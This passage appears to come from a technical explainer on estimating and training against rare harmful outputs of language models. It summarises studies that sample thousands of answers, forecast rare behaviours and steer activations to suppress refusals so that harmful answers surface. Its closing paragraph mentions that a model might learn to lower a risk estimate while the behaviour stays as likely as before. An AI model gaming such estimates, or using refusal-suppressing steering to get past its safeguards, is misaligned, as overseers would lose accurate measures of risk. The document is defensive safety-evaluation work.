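where L is the highest possible loss, n the number of pairs, and τ_min the lowest temperature that the analysis allows. To keep this factor constant, n has to grow in proportion to exp(L/τ_min). (The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which in its usual form would give the square of the exponential.)

Suppose that most losses are close to zero, but a pair with loss L occurs with probability exp(−L/τ). This pair adds exp(−L/τ) × exp(L/τ) = 1 to the average of exp(loss/τ), about as much as all the other pairs together. An estimate that misses the pair is therefore about half the true average, and it takes around exp(L/τ) samples to see the pair once.

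For L = 5, that is about 150 samples at τ = 1, 22,000 at τ = 0.5, and 5 × 10²¹ at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.005, which Xu and colleagues used for their larger models, even a maximum loss of 0.69 would give a factor of about 10⁶⁰. The bound therefore gives no practical assurance for those runs, but it is a worst-case guarantee, and training can work well without it. WDPO's bound is much less demanding because it depends on the square of the highest loss instead of an exponential.

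### Answers that the model could give but hasn't

Drawing more pairs from a distribution that lacks a behaviour will never produce an example of it. Sampling the model's own answers, as risk-averse RLHF does, could produce one, because a language model gives some probability to every possible next token, and so to every text, unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens. A KL ball around the model therefore excludes no answer. But the opponent works with a finite sample, in which any answer the model hasn't yet given has a weight of zero.

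Angell and colleagues measured how much a small sample can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no attempt to trick them. For each request, they collected the answer made up of the model's most likely tokens and 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most-likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
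|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could explain part of the figures in the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge usually makes fewer mistakes than that, but its error rate could depend on which model's answers it is judging.

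### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An evaluation may use 1,000 queries, while a deployed model may receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare behaviours at that larger scale. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the behaviour in question. They then use these probabilities to forecast the highest one among many more queries.

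Their method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They assume that −log p falls as a power of n, where p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries. They estimate the exponent from the ten riskiest queries in the evaluation and extrapolate. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n, p reaches 0.002 for 10,000 queries and 0.017 for 100,000.

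Jones and colleagues tested a forecasting method on Claude models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time.

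The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 in base-10 logarithms). If this covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A forecast based on only ten queries is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution, which won't hold if attackers adapt. In most tests, the behaviour was producing one specific sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the errors were much lower, at a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 in base-10 logarithms).

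Jones and colleagues also found in their forecasts that the chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler problem with a known answer. They tested methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a language model's top choice on random text, using models with one, two or four layers. They ran each model on more than four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 inputs.

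One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare event more common, then multiplies each success by p/q, where p is the input's original probability. Wu and Hilton chose q so that an input's weight grows exponentially with the model's score for the target token, just as the opponent in a KL ball gives inputs weights that grow exponentially with their loss. The other approach, which they call activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the event. Its best version splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 observations into over four billion artificial ones.

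Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but they had first adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods on the same task without that adjustment. Importance sampling often found no successes for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

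Parulekar and Liu's method moves towards the rare event in stages. It starts with typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive, so nine stages that each keep one in ten would give 10⁻⁹. The method's estimates were centred closer to the truth but more scattered. It did better when the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, whereas activation extrapolation did better when the score penalised underestimates much more heavily, as a safety audit might.

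### Finding rare answers in full texts

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to make refusals less likely, then sample answers from this steered model. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶ and the steered model gives it with probability 10⁻². In 1,000 samples from the steered model, the answer appears about ten times. Each appearance counts as 10⁻⁶/10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is about 10 × 10⁻⁴/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the original model's probability.

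The steered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. If it rarely produces one kind, most samples will miss that kind and the estimate will usually be too low. To limit this problem, Angell and colleagues blend the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

With 500 samples, the method could estimate harmful-answer probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The same number of ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one such answer. The estimates were checked against 10,000 ordinary samples, but only for requests where those samples included a harmful answer. The check therefore gives little evidence that much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, are accurate.

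Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, don't need a second model. They cut a text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result according to a score. After many steps, the texts follow the distribution

p(y) exp(−λ φ(y)) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−λ φ)].

Here p is the model's original distribution and φ is the score. If φ is a loss and λ = −1/τ, this is the opponent's worst-case distribution, and τ log Z is the entropic risk. Their estimate of Z therefore also gives an estimate of the risk-averse objective.

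A test of the method searched the output of TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, for text that a readability formula rates as very difficult. With about 400 million tokens for each method, it found texts orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling could find. One story repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times, which no human would write. The readability scores of such texts lay far outside the range of the training data, but the model still gave them fairly high probabilities, which shows that a model can acquire a behaviour that its training data lack.

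Harmful behaviour may be harder to find this way, because the harm score cannot guide the search if it is exactly zero for almost every answer. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoothly varying substitute, such as a reward model's output.

### Correcting the weights of failures found by searching

A developer could use such samples to train against the worst answers. Let c be the cost of an answer, π the model and q the distribution that supplied the samples. Entropic risk needs an average over π, which one can rewrite as an average over q:

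E_π[exp(c/τ)] = E_q[ (π/q) exp(c/τ) ].

Each answer's weight is then proportional to (π/q) exp(c/τ). The factor π/q corrects for how the developer found the answer, and exp(c/τ) makes the objective risk-averse.

Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer with a loss of 5 once in 10,000 answers, that all other answers have a loss of 0.1, and that a steered version of the model gives the harmful answer half the time. A batch of 64 answers from the steered model then contains about 32 harmful ones. Without the correction, the entropic risk at τ = 1 appears to be 4.3, and the harmful answers get 99% of the weight. With the correction, the risk is 0.11 and they get 1.3%, the same values the developer would get by averaging over every answer the original model might give. Steering with the correction therefore leaves the objective unchanged but puts harmful answers in every batch.

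Other objectives and samplers need different corrections:

- For CVaR, the developer has to find the worst fraction α using the corrected weights. At α = 0.05, the uncorrected tail in the example would consist entirely of harmful answers. In the corrected tail, they make up 0.2%.
- Samples from Dorman and colleagues' method with λ = −1/τ already follow the worst-case distribution, so they should all count equally. Multiplying by exp(c/τ) again would have the same effect as halving τ.

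The developer also has to recompute π/q after each update, because π has changed. For long answers, the ratio is a product over hundreds of tokens, so a few samples may get most of the weight.

A corrected weight of 1.3% may seem too low for a serious failure. The developer can raise it by assigning the failure a higher penalty, lowering τ or using a KL ball. Leaving out the correction also raises it, but by an amount that depends on how strongly the developer steered the other model, not on how serious the failure is.

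The correction can't help with a behaviour that is missing from a fixed preference dataset, because any pair that shows it has an original probability of zero and therefore a corrected weight of zero. The developer has to add pairs that show the behaviour and decide how common they should be. An estimate of how often the deployed model produces the behaviour is a reasonable starting point for that frequency.

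Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train on them. Adversarial training only works on failures that the search finds. With activation extrapolation, a developer might be able to adjust the model's parameters to lower a behaviour's estimated probability directly, without ever finding an example. Wu and Hilton didn't train any models this way. Because the estimates can be very inaccurate, a model might learn to lower the estimate while the behaviour stays as likely as before.
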